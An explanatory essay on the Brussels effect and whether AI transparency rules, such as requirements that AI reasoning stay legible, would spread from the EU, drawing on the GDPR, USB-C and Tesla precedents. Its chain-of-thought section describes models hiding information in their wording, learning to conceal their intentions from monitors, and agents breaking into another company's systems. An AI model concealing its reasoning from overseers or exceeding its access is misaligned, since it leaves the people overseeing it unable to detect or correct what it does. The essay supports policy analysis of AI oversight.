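# The Brussels effect and AI transparency requirements

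## What the Brussels effect is and what a legibility requirement would demand

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU's borders, either because companies find it simplest to follow them everywhere or because other governments write similar laws. The charging port on the iPhone is a familiar case. In October 2022 the Council of the EU approved a law on common chargers. Under that law, phones, tablets, headphones and a list of other devices sold in the EU had to have a USB-C port from 28 December 2024 (European Commission, *EU common charger rules*, 2024).

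Apple had its own port, Lightning, and had contested the EU law as unnecessary, as DW reported in *Apple unveils iPhone with USB-C charger in line with EU law* (2023). A year before the switch, its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, said, "Obviously we'll have to comply." In September 2023, fifteen months ahead of the deadline, Apple put USB-C on the iPhone 15 and, according to Jones (2023), in *Get ready to replace all your iPhone charging cables*, made it the company-wide standard. Apple made the switch worldwide even though the law covered only devices on sale in the EU.

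It is harder to tell how much of this the EU caused. Some of Apple's laptops already had USB-C, and the new port let the company advertise much faster file transfers on its more expensive phones. At the launch, an Apple vice president presented the change as joining "a universally accepted standard" and did not mention the EU. Jones nonetheless thought EU regulation drove the change more than Apple's own product plans did. Most likely, the law determined the timing of a change that Apple might have made eventually.

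Lawyers would call Apple's choice a *de facto* Brussels effect: companies apply one jurisdiction's rule in other markets although no law there requires it. A *de jure* Brussels effect occurs when other governments adopt laws modelled on that jurisdiction's rule. Chargers may be an example of this too. Saudi Arabia made USB-C mandatory for a nearly identical list of devices on 1 January 2025, four days after the EU, and both chose April 2026 for laptops. The Saudi regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, did not mention the EU in its announcement, but it gave the same reasons as the EU, lower costs for consumers and less electronic waste (CST, 2025). The Saudi authorities could have made these decisions independently, but the timing suggests that they took the EU's dates into account.

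### Where the idea comes from

The idea behind the Brussels effect is older than the term. In *Trading Up* (1995), the American political scientist David Vogel argued that global trade could lead countries to raise their standards, which he called the "California effect". Many people in the 1990s expected a "race to the bottom" instead, with countries cutting their standards to attract business. California had a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules. Manufacturers had to meet those rules to sell there, and since one production line is cheaper than two, they had a reason to build everything to the Californian standard.

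Strict standards can also spread through lobbying. Once an exporter has learned to meet a strict foreign standard, it may lobby for a similar law at home, which would let it make a single product and put its less prepared rivals at a disadvantage. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) describes how strict emission limits spread from the United States to Europe in the 1980s. German car makers already built cars for the stricter American limits, which strengthened the German government's bargaining position when it pressed for tighter limits across the European Community.

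Perkins and Neumayer also tested the idea on a large sample of developing countries. Those that exported cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission limits tended to have stricter limits themselves. This association is better evidence than a few anecdotes, but it doesn't prove that trade caused the laws. Earlier studies, which mostly looked at a country's overall openness to trade, found mixed results.

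*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied the argument to the EU and gave the effect its present name. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, expanded the article into a book with the same title in 2020. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives everyday examples, including Americans' make-up and breakfast cereal and the soft-plastic toys that disappeared from McDonald's Happy Meals. The EU spreads its rules this way without treaties or threats. Companies often dislike a rule but follow it because losing European customers would cost them more, provided that certain conditions hold, including a large enough market. Some critics call this regulatory imperialism. Bradford disagrees and sees it mostly as a by-product of the EU's efforts to build a single market at home.

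Scholars define the de jure Brussels effect differently. In Bradford's account, it grows out of the de facto effect, when companies that have already adjusted to an EU rule lobby their own governments to adopt it. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the EU's AI law while it was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) count any foreign rule that EU regulation has influenced. A government might copy a rule because it seems well designed, adopt it through an international standards body, or adopt it to ease trade with Europe. The wider definition is more useful because there is little evidence of the lobbying route for EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, for which anyone had demonstrated it.

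The Brussels effect may not fit AI at all. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, places it at one end of a spectrum, where the rest of the world accepts the EU as rule-setter. Further along, regulators in several places face the same poorly understood technology, try different instruments and borrow what seems to work for others. Crum expects the influence of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, to look more like this, with the EU learning from other regulators as well as teaching them.

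### Four kinds of transparency rule

A phone either has a USB-C port or it doesn't, but "transparency" is a much looser requirement for an AI system. Lawmakers use the word for duties that have little in common, four of which need to be distinguished.

The lightest requirement is a *user notice*, in which a company tells people that they are dealing with AI. This could be a line at the top of a customer-service chat or a label on an AI-generated video. The notice doesn't have to reveal anything about how the system works.

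In a *regulator report*, the developer measures how well humans can follow its model's reasoning and gives the result to an authority. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a suitable measure. A language model that researchers have calibrated against human ratings scores samples of the written reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), according to whether a person who knows the language could follow them unaided. The developer then publishes the average for each type of task. Davies and Bearman address their proposal to developers, but a legislature could require the same number. They point out that such reporting "would not constrain what developers do, only what they report". In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability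 compared to previous models", and released it anyway.

An *explanation* is for the person who uses a particular output or is affected by it. A bank whose AI system rejects a loan application might have to tell the applicant that her existing debts and short employment history counted most against her. The explanation covers one decision and is written for a layperson. Unless the law forbids it, the bank could produce the explanation afterwards with a different tool.

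A *limit on the model* is more intrusive because it governs how the system itself operates. The developer may offer only systems that act on plans or reasoning humans can follow. Suppose a firm puts an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, in charge of its servers. Under this limit, the agent would have to write out its plan in words an engineer could read and check. It could not act on a plan that existed only as numbers inside the network.

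Only this limit is a legibility requirement in the full sense, meaning a duty to keep the AI system's plan or reasoning understandable to the humans who must check it. Requiring developers to measure legibility and report it to a regulator doesn't stop them from letting it decline. An explanation is written to be understood, but it may not be the reasoning that produced the decision.

Events in 2026 added urgency to the case for something stronger than reporting. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After this and similar incidents, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in AI capability must not come at the expense of scrutability, people's ability to examine what a system is doing. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would probably have caught them,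 had it been running. That claim assumes the written reasoning would have revealed what the agents were doing.

### Chain of thought

The written reasoning is the model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate text it writes before its answer. If asked which of two trains arrives first, the model may write down both departure times, add the journey times and compare the totals before replying. Many of the recent advances in AI have come from models that write long chains of thought. These chains also give an overseer something to inspect. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is a unique opportunity for safety, because a monitor can search the text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They also warn that some misbehaviour goes undetected and that developers' design decisions could easily destroy the opportunity.

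Monitorability is broader than legibility. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well overseers can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. Chain of thought is one source of such evidence.

A chain of thought can also be readable and still mislead. Researchers call it *faithful* if its steps match the process that actually led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that this process is hard to read from a model's internal workings, so researchers look for inconsistencies in its behaviour instead. For example, they might ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then ask the reverse in a new conversation. An unfaithful model may answer yes both times, with a plausible argument each time. Because the two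 answers contradict each other, researchers suspect that something else, perhaps a tendency to say yes, determined them before the model wrote its arguments. Models that write long chains before answering were more faithful than others by this measure, but not entirely faithful.

Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which the text and the computation can come apart, with a test for each:

- The model has its answer as soon as it has processed the prompt, and the chain is a justification after the fact. Researchers check for this by planting a hint in the prompt that shifts the answer and seeing whether the chain mentions it.
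- The model needs to write the chain to get to the answer, but the words don't correspond to the calculation going on underneath. Here researchers alter the chain and see whether performance falls as it should.
- The model carries information in its choice or order of words, where a human reader would never notice it. Researchers reword the chain while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

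No single test catches all three. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes another approach that suits the loan example. If the chain of thought gives low income as the reason for refusing the loan, researchers raise only the income in the prompt and run the model again. If the model still refuses, low income probably wasn't the reason. So the problem goes beyond limits on the model, because a bank that copied the chain of thought into its letter to the applicant could give her a false explanation in good faith.

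Even plain readability is less secure than it was. In one report on agents that had misbehaved, OpenAI printed "translations" of their reasoning beside the original, presumably because ordinary readers could not have understood it. Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) examined how well models solve problems with no chain of thought, and how far they can control what their chains show. Models that had become better at predicting text in the first stage of training also reasoned better without a chain, and some changes of architecture had the same effect. Later stages of training could increase models' control over their chains. OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but it concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through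 their chains of thought as they grow more capable. A developer has little to gain from announcing this, which is a reason to believe it. Google DeepMind was milder in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, saying that monitoring had become "more challenging" than with earlier models but that the chain of thought was still legible and informative.

Anyone drafting a limit on the model would therefore have to decide what it means for humans to "follow" its reasoning. Readability is fairly easy to test, but a model could pass while the computation that mattered happened outside the text. An overseer wants text that faithfully reflects that computation, and there is no settled way to certify that text is faithful. Davies and Bearman warn that when developers penalise particular content in a chain of thought during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. A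 law that judged chains of thought by their appearance could push developers towards that kind of training.

A charging port raised none of these difficulties, and it spread. It is unclear which of the four rules could spread from one jurisdiction in the same way, through companies' choices or through imitation by other governments. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover only the chatbots and agents that companies sell worldwide, or also the systems that developers keep for their own use and those that armed forces run.

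## How a company chooses between one worldwide product and two

Apple chose to sell one phone everywhere, but other companies keep separate versions for separate markets. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes so that they could vary prices, release dates and content by region, and car makers fit different technology where emission limits differ. Bradford gives both examples as limits of the Brussels effect, and her theory tries to explain why companies sell some products in one version worldwide and others in several.

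### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that companies will apply a jurisdiction's rules abroad only if five conditions are met. The first is that the jurisdiction has a large market. Its size matters relative to the rest of a company's business, so the same law can affect one exporter much more than another. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had almost no influence on American manufacturers, who sold hardly any cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers, who sold many there, adapted.

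The second condition is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that ignore them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. The third is a preference for strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard will usually meet the laxer ones as well, so a lax standard does not spread this way. Until the 1980s the United States tended to have the stricter consumer and environmental rules, and European companies adjusted to them, but the roles then reversed.

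Fourth, the rules must apply to inelastic targets, meaning ones that cannot easily move out of reach. Consumers are inelastic because very few people would emigrate to buy a different product. Capital is much more mobile, so an EU tax on financial transactions might simply push trading to other financial centres. The same question arose over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set strict standards of corporate governance in the United States. A decade later, scholars still disagreed about whether it had raised standards worldwide or driven foreign companies off American stock exchanges.

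Bradford's last condition is non-divisibility, which means that the company cannot treat its markets separately or finds that doing so isn't worth the money. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the American authorities had cleared it. Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the European decision ended the deal everywhere. The obstacle may also be technical, as when a company cannot tell which of its data come from Europe, though Bradford notes that new technology may remove such obstacles.

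Companies that sell one product worldwide most often do so for economic reasons. Dow Chemical announced that all its products would meet REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever they were sold. An American farmer could grow EU-approved varieties of genetically modified crops for Europe and other varieties for the home market, but would have to keep pollen, machinery, storage and shipping containers separate from planting to delivery, so some farmers have preferred to grow only what the EU allows.

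Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, described the five conditions as cumulative and said that non-divisibility does "the most analytical work". The first four conditions explain why a company obeys a rule in Europe, but only non-divisibility explains why it would obey the rule elsewhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung revise parts of this theory. They consider industry structure as well as market size, because a rule spreads through companies that sell in several places. The EU's chemical rules spread abroad because the chemical industry is highly international, while its metal rules did not spread, because metal companies mostly sell within one region. Siegmann and Anderljung also point out that EU rules can spread without being the strictest on every point, as long as they require something that other jurisdictions do not.

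Siegmann and Anderljung's more important changes are to Bradford's last two conditions. Her fourth condition is mainly about whether the people and companies under a rule can escape it. Siegmann and Anderljung also consider buyers outside the EU, who don't have to follow the rule and may prefer a rival's product to the compliant one. They replace the fifth condition, non-divisibility, which sounds like a fixed property of a product, with a comparison between the cost of selling the compliant version everywhere and the cost of keeping a second version. This makes the Brussels effect a matter of degree, and the same product can be divisible under one rule and indivisible under another.

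### Staying in the market or leaving it

Before choosing between one version and two, a company has to decide whether to keep selling in Europe at all. It weighs its European earnings against the cost of adapting the product, the running cost of compliance and the cost of proving compliance to the authorities, which Siegmann and Anderljung call the verification cost. Even a small verification cost can cause friction. Tesla balked at a €365,000 bill from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, for reviewing its driver-assistance software, and pressed RDW to scale the review back. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes the emails, which Reuters obtained.

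The European Commission estimated that its 2021 draft of the AI Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants. A study it had ordered gave an estimate as high as 17%. The Commission called its own estimate a theoretical maximum, because it assumed that companies did not already meet any of the law's requirements. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI. A company with healthy profit margins would not give up that much business to avoid a cost of this size.

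Some companies might leave the EU market. A small developer has fewer European customers over whom to spread the fixed cost of complying with EU rules, and a large one may even benefit when small rivals leave. A company can also launch elsewhere first and come to Europe once it has dealt with the rules. Business customers have more freedom than consumers, since a manufacturer could build its next factory outside the EU if European rules on AI in machinery were too burdensome. Siegmann and Anderljung thought such rules were more likely to affect new investment than to make existing factories move.

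### One version or two

Suppose the company stays. It has now paid to develop a compliant version, so that cost no longer affects what it does elsewhere. The remaining choice depends on four quantities:

- R is what the company earns in a year outside the EU when it sells the version it would choose there if European rules did not exist.
- L is the share of R that it would lose by selling the compliant version instead, because that version is worse or dearer.
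- V is the extra yearly cost of complying outside the EU as well as inside it.
- D is the duplication cost, the yearly cost of building and maintaining a second version.

With one version, the company earns R − L×R − V outside the EU. With two versions, it earns R − D. Selling one version therefore pays when

L × R + V < D

and the largest loss the company would accept, its break-even loss, is (D − V)/R.

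This formula simplifies the inequality in Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 study, which compares the revenue from each version directly and counts separately what a company with two versions would spend on meeting the laws of other countries. Here, D would have to include any such spending. The formula also uses yearly amounts, so a company that spent €600 million on a second model and used it for two years would count €300 million a year.

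Suppose a company earns €20 billion a year outside the EU, and the EU starts requiring it to send regulators a report on its model. The report makes no difference to customers, so L is zero. Complying outside the EU too would cost €10 million, while building a second model to avoid doing so would cost €300 million. The company therefore sells one model everywhere, and the rule spreads beyond the EU.

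If the rule made the product worse, the company would accept a loss of up to (300 − 10)/20,000, or 1.45% of its earnings outside the EU, which is €290 million a year. At a loss of 2%, it would build the second version. The threshold is low because the company earns so much outside the EU, and all of its customers there would get the less attractive product. If R were €40 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 0.7%. The EU's relative size therefore matters, because a company that earns more elsewhere loses more by selling a product designed for Europe worldwide.

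Siegmann and Anderljung note that companies decide whether to stay in Europe at the same time as they decide whether to sell one version or two. Under the reporting duty in the example, staying in Europe costs the company €10 million on top of the cost of complying there. Under a rule that cut earnings elsewhere by 5%, the company would lose €1 billion by selling one version, so it would sell two and pay €300 million. If its European profits after compliance were less than €300 million, it would do better to leave.

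V is small for many digital products, because serving one more customer costs little once the software exists. But V can be larger for duties that need people. One 2021 report suggested that Facebook used between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and the number of moderators tends to grow with the number of users. A rule requiring human staff to supervise an AI system could have a similar cost structure. The company would design the supervisors' screens once, for Europe, but would have to hire more supervisors for every new market.

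L is harder to estimate and can even be negative. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the CE mark, the EU's label for products that meet its safety rules, as a sign of quality. A compliant AI system might sell better for the same reason, particularly where customers can't judge for themselves whether it is safe or fair. A company may also fear the reaction if it gives Europeans a safer product than everyone else. Critics have attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and employees of large technology companies have publicly protested their employers' conduct. L rises, however, if compliance makes a system slower or less accurate. Buyers outside the EU can usually switch to a non-compliant rival, while buyers inside it must choose another compliant product or do without. If a rule required AI reasoning to stay readable, L would be the most disputed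 figure.

### Early and late forks

D depends mainly on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung use the programming term "fork" for the point where one line of development splits into two. An AI developer typically chooses a design, gathers data, trains a model on the data, adjusts the model for particular uses, tests it and puts it behind a user interface. A fork at the interface comes late in this process and costs little. For example, a company can show a user notice only to Europeans.

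Splitting a product into two versions early in development, at the data or training stage, is expensive. A requirement that the training data be more representative might force the company to collect new data and train a new model on it. By one estimate, training GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost $4.6 million. At that time the computing power used to train leading models was doubling about every six months, so the price of a second training run was rising quickly. The company would also lose economies of scale, because each model would have fewer users whose behaviour it could learn from.

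In the example above, if the second version needed only a change of settings, at a cost of €12 million a year, the break-even loss would fall from 1.45% to 0.01%, or €2 million. The company would then apply almost any unwelcome rule only in Europe.

Tesla has for years offered different versions of its driver-assistance software in different regions. Electrek's *Tesla is nerfing Autopilot for Model S/X in Europe* (2019) reported that Autopilot was much more limited in Europe than in North America by the end of 2019. The reason was Regulation 79 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UN/ECE), which covers steering equipment and applies in European countries and some others. It isn't an EU law, but companies face the same choice under it. In an earlier update that year, Tesla limited how far the steering wheel could turn while Autopilot was steering and required automatic lane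 changes to start within five seconds of the driver signalling. Tesla confirmed to Electrek that it made these changes to comply with the regulation. The Drive's *Tesla Limits Autopilot in Europe Due to New UN ECE Regulations* explained that the steering limit reflected a cap on sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared.

Tesla left its cars in other markets unchanged because sending them the same update would have removed features that drivers had paid for, and it could confine the change to Europe with a software update. It did the same when it later began to require drivers to signal before the car would take a motorway exit. According to its release notes, reprinted in IoT World Today's *It's not the first time Tesla has had an issue* (2022), this change affected only markets under the UN/ECE rules.

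The European version still has its own settings. By October 2026, the Netherlands and seven other countries had approved Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and approval across the EU depended on a vote by regulators from all 27 member states (The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026)). That vote could take place on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the software may exceed the speed limit in Europe (Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026)). Tesla has kept separate settings for seven years, which suggests that the second version is cheap to maintain, although Tesla doesn't publish the cost.

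AI might generally be easier to split into regional versions than physical goods. Brookings' commentary on the draft law, *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, argues that writing separate code for Europe would be somewhat inefficient but much easier than building two conveyor belts. It makes an exception for platforms whose users all interact with one another. LinkedIn, for example, recommends jobs and candidates across borders, so its algorithms have no obvious European part to change separately.

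Siegmann and Anderljung expect a company to choose one worldwide product only where a rule demands deep changes. Even LinkedIn could meet some requirements with a shallow change for Europe, such as filtering results or having a person check them. Siegmann and Anderljung are probably right that the depth of the change matters more than the type of product. The comparison with conveyor belts is convincing for the software around a model, but less so for the model itself, because training has large up-front costs, as a factory does.

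### Telling European customers apart

A company that sells two versions has to know which customers should get which. It can check a customer's IP address, ask where the customer lives, or offer the compliant version only through European app stores. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of identifying customers to be low and mostly fixed, assuming regulators would accept a good-faith effort. The cost would rise if regulators fined companies heavily for mistakes, because companies would then check more carefully.

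A developer may also be unable to tell from a customer's location whether EU rules apply. The draft AI Act covered companies outside the EU if the output of their system was used there. An American firm might use an AI tool in Ohio to rank applicants for a job in Lyon, and the European rules would apply even though the developer's customer was American. Developers worried about such cases would have a reason to supply the compliant version more widely, at least to business customers.

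Some companies have already paid to separate their markets. Banks routinely adapt their products to national rules. China, India and Indonesia require companies to keep or process certain data inside the country, so companies that do business there must separate their operations to some degree. For these companies, D is only the cost of separating further, and a new European rule is less likely to spread. Siegmann and Anderljung expected little de facto effect on China, partly because Chinese companies that operated abroad tended to have separate products already.

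### Why a few large companies may converge

L is fixed in the formula, but it depends on what competitors do. A company that sells a compliant and slightly worse product worldwide can lose customers to rivals, but it loses less if every major company does the same, because customers then have no better product to switch to.

Suppose the invented company, whose break-even loss is 1.45%, has a handful of rivals with similar costs. A company would lose 3% of its earnings outside the EU, or €600 million, if it alone switched to one worldwide version, so it would keep two. If all the others had already switched, it would lose only 1%, or €200 million, and would follow them. Whether all the companies keep two versions or all sell one, the pattern can last because no single company gains by breaking it. They could all switch without an agreement, but each would need some reason to expect the others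 to do the same.

Firms are more likely to settle on a single worldwide version in an industry with few competitors, because each can watch all the others. Large firms also have more European revenue to cover the fixed cost and a more visible reputation to protect. Siegmann and Anderljung point to the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large technology companies applied worldwide. This is one example, and it may not generalize, because moderating speech differently in each country has problems of its own. A single version is less likely if a strong competitor sells nothing in Europe, since that company never had to develop a compliant version and can attract customers who dislike the others' product.

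### When two jurisdictions' rules conflict

Siegmann and Anderljung assume, as a simplification, that a product that complies with EU rules also complies with the rules everywhere else. If it didn't, the company might not be able to sell a single version worldwide.

Even if no jurisdiction has the strictest rules on every point, one product may still be able to satisfy them all. If the company can't separate its markets, Bradford expects it to combine the strictest parts of each set of rules. The product would then be stricter than any single government required.

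Contradictory rules are more serious. Siegmann and Anderljung discuss a passage in the draft AI Act that required training data for high-risk systems to take account of where the system would be used. On a very strict reading, companies might have had to train their European systems only on European data. If another large market demanded the same for its own data, no single model could be legal in both. Without a second version, the company would lose all its earnings in that market, so L in the formula would be all of those earnings rather than the loss from disappointed customers.

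The second version would then change the choice in every other country too. Because the company has to build it anyway, D drops out of the comparison, apart from the small cost of deciding which version goes where. In the invented example, the break-even loss for the remaining countries falls from 1.45% to slightly below zero, so they get the compliant version only if their customers prefer it. One contradictory law in one big market can therefore weaken the Brussels effect in countries that have no rule of their own.

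This gives companies a motive to oppose contradictory laws, and Brookings expected LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft, to resist any foreign rules that clashed with the EU's. It also gives an advantage to the first government to legislate. Other governments may avoid contradicting a rule that their exporters already follow, and companies that have paid to comply with it are more likely to follow it in countries without one. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be the first major jurisdiction to pass a comprehensive AI law and thought that parts of it were likely to spread through companies' choices. But they already saw competition to legislate first, since China had regulated recommendation algorithms and was proposing rules for systems that generate content.

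## What happened after the EU's data protection law

The best-known precedent for an EU rule on AI is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 25 May 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung write that in 2019 both Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the European Commission, called for a GDPR for AI.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, before it collects or uses personal data. People can make the company correct their data, erase it or hand over a copy that they can take to a competitor. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before 2018, the maximum ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022).

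The law covers websites based in the EU wherever their visitors are, and websites based elsewhere when they target people in the EU. It does not cover an American website's dealings with an American visitor. If a company gave that visitor GDPR-style protection anyway, that would be a de facto Brussels effect.

### What companies announced and what they did

In the spring of 2018, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies that they said met the GDPR, and applied them to users worldwide, including in the United States. Bradford and others took this as strong evidence for the Brussels effect. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung report that this put pressure on Australian software firms that had no customers in the EU.

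Facebook treated its users less uniformly than it had announced. Frankenreiter (2022) describes in *Cost-Based California Effects* how, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook replaced its European subsidiary with an American company as the service provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Keeping the European subsidiary would have brought those users under the GDPR. Some commentators think Facebook made the change mainly to keep European regulators away from them. Facebook also said in April 2018 that it would use facial recognition only on people who turned the feature on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but the US government later alleged in a complaint against the company that it was on automatically for many Americans.

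Other companies extended rights and then withdrew them. Under Airbnb's American privacy policy of April 2018, all users could ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019 Airbnb limited this to users "in certain jurisdictions". WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, changed its privacy terms in 2021 but applied some of the most criticised parts only outside Europe.

*Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR* (2019) records that a few companies stopped serving visitors in the EU for a time, including the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and QQ.com, one of China's most visited websites.

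### What the privacy policies promised

Anecdotes like these don't show how common each response was. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, before California's own privacy law took effect. Of these, 357 belonged to services based outside the EU and popular in the United States. The other 336 were German and British websites, which had to comply with the EU law and so served as a benchmark for compliance.

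The American policies changed by widely varying amounts. On average, about a fifth of their text was new in the two weeks around 25 May 2018. But between April and July, 133 of the 357 websites, including Amazon's American site, added nothing, and only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did.

New text in a privacy policy was also a poor indicator that users had gained new rights. Frankenreiter and a co-author checked a random sample of 246 websites, 150 of them American, by hand for nine things the GDPR requires, such as a right to erasure. They scored each American policy separately for what it gave Europeans and what it gave Americans. In October 2018 the average score was 2.98 for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Of the 150 American websites, 58 openly treated Europeans better. Only 10 of the 150 gave Americans more than half of the nine items, while 52 gave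 Europeans that many.

In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) reached a result much more favourable to the Brussels effect. They compared the privacy policies that 177 firms showed to European and American users and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. They concluded that European standards spread because running two standards inside one firm is costly, and found no support for the idea that firms feared European fines for their American policies.

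These findings are less contradictory than they look. Frankenreiter found many companies that published a single policy for everyone but limited the new rights to Europeans. A company can also treat everyone alike by giving everyone few rights. Davis says in NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview about the study, that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR and that compliance is imperfect in the EU too. The 75% figure is good evidence that firms prefer one document, but weaker evidence that Americans received European rights.

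The researchers disagree more seriously about the cause. If websites adopted one standard to avoid the cost of keeping two versions, small websites should have been the most likely to do so, because they have fewer users over whom to spread that cost. Frankenreiter found the opposite among the 70 American websites that strengthened their policies for any of their users. Websites with more visitors were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same rights, while the share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. He suspects that large companies wanted good publicity or a reputation for protecting privacy. The sample is small, but the result fits the behaviour of Google and Facebook, whose every policy change made the news.

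Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that having an office in the EU was the strongest predictor of whether a firm extended GDPR terms to the US. They suggest that in-house lawyers pass norms along, so the American branch takes the GDPR seriously because its European colleagues do. They also found that firms were more likely to extend terms that were cheap to honour, as a cost explanation would predict.

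### What websites did with the data

Companies don't always follow their privacy policies, so Peukert and colleagues studied what websites actually did. When someone opens a web page, it usually contacts other companies' servers to load advertisements, videos or tools that measure traffic. Each contact can pass on data about the visitor, and some of the servers place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same person later. The study counted these contacts on 110,706 websites for the twelve months before the GDPR took effect and the six months after.

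The researchers sorted the websites by where the owner was based and whether the site had a European audience, judging the audience by web address, language and traffic. The table shows how much the number of outside servers a site contacted changed when the law took effect, after allowing for the existing trend.

| Owner based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside servers | Servers that placed cookies |
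|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside EU | Outside EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites that the law did not cover also cut back, but less than a third as much as websites whose owner and audience were both European. By mid-November 2018, the websites not covered were contacting more outside servers than before the law took effect. Their use of cookies returned to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell again on all kinds of websites, around the time that the Safari and Firefox browsers began blocking many tracking cookies.

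Peukert and colleagues call the drop outside the law's reach a hint of a Brussels effect. The timing is suggestive, but without a comparison group that the GDPR left untouched, they can't be sure that the law caused it. The drop also fits the theory poorly, because these websites had no European audience as far as the researchers could tell, so most of them had no compliant European version to extend to everyone else. Uncertainty is a likelier explanation, since nobody knew in 2018 how European regulators would decide whether a foreign website "targeted" Europeans. A cautious owner might have removed a few trackers until this became clearer.

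Most of the reduction came from less popular websites, with little sign of one among the thousand most visited, although the largest sites were the most likely to promise Americans the same rights. The GDPR may even have helped Google, the biggest supplier of these tools. Google lost some business when the law took effect, but its rivals lost relatively more, so its market share rose.

Eight years after the law took effect, popular websites track visitors from Europe much less than visitors from elsewhere. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular websites through servers in ten countries and counted the trackers each site contacted. They found 50.5% fewer on average from Germany and Spain than from the eight countries outside the EU. Since these were the same websites, their owners must have been detecting visitors' locations and changing the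 pages accordingly.

Yu and colleagues also found that 28% of the websites showed a cookie banner, the pop-up that asks for consent to tracking, in all ten countries. They see this as a "moderate Brussels effect", but conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people inside the EU. The effect may be weaker than they suggest, because Brazil, India, South Korea, Singapore and South Africa all require consent for tracking under their own rules, and banners there may be a response to local law. Banners on the same sites in California and Australia, where companies may track people until they object, are better evidence of a de facto effect.

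Companies voluntarily extended the GDPR's requirements furthest beyond Europe when compliance was cheap. A consent banner costs a website little, but giving up trackers costs it advertising revenue, so website owners mostly limited that change to Europe.

### Laws modelled on Europe's

Governments followed the EU more readily than companies did. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf ranks other legislatures' adoption of GDPR provisions among the most important forms of the Brussels effect, and stresses that it did not happen through the corporate route Bradford describes. By his count, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 145 countries had comprehensive data protection laws by 2021. In 2019 and 2020, thirteen countries passed their first such law and thirteen others updated theirs, and the GDPR influenced almost all of these laws.

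The EU gives other countries a reason to adopt similar laws. A company may send personal data from the EU to a foreign country without further safeguards only if the European Commission has made an *adequacy decision*, a finding that the country protects data about as well as the EU does. Japan raised its standards and then received one. By 2022 the Commission had approved 14 jurisdictions, including Argentina, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Commission reviews its decisions every four years, so a country that later weakens its law risks losing its approval.

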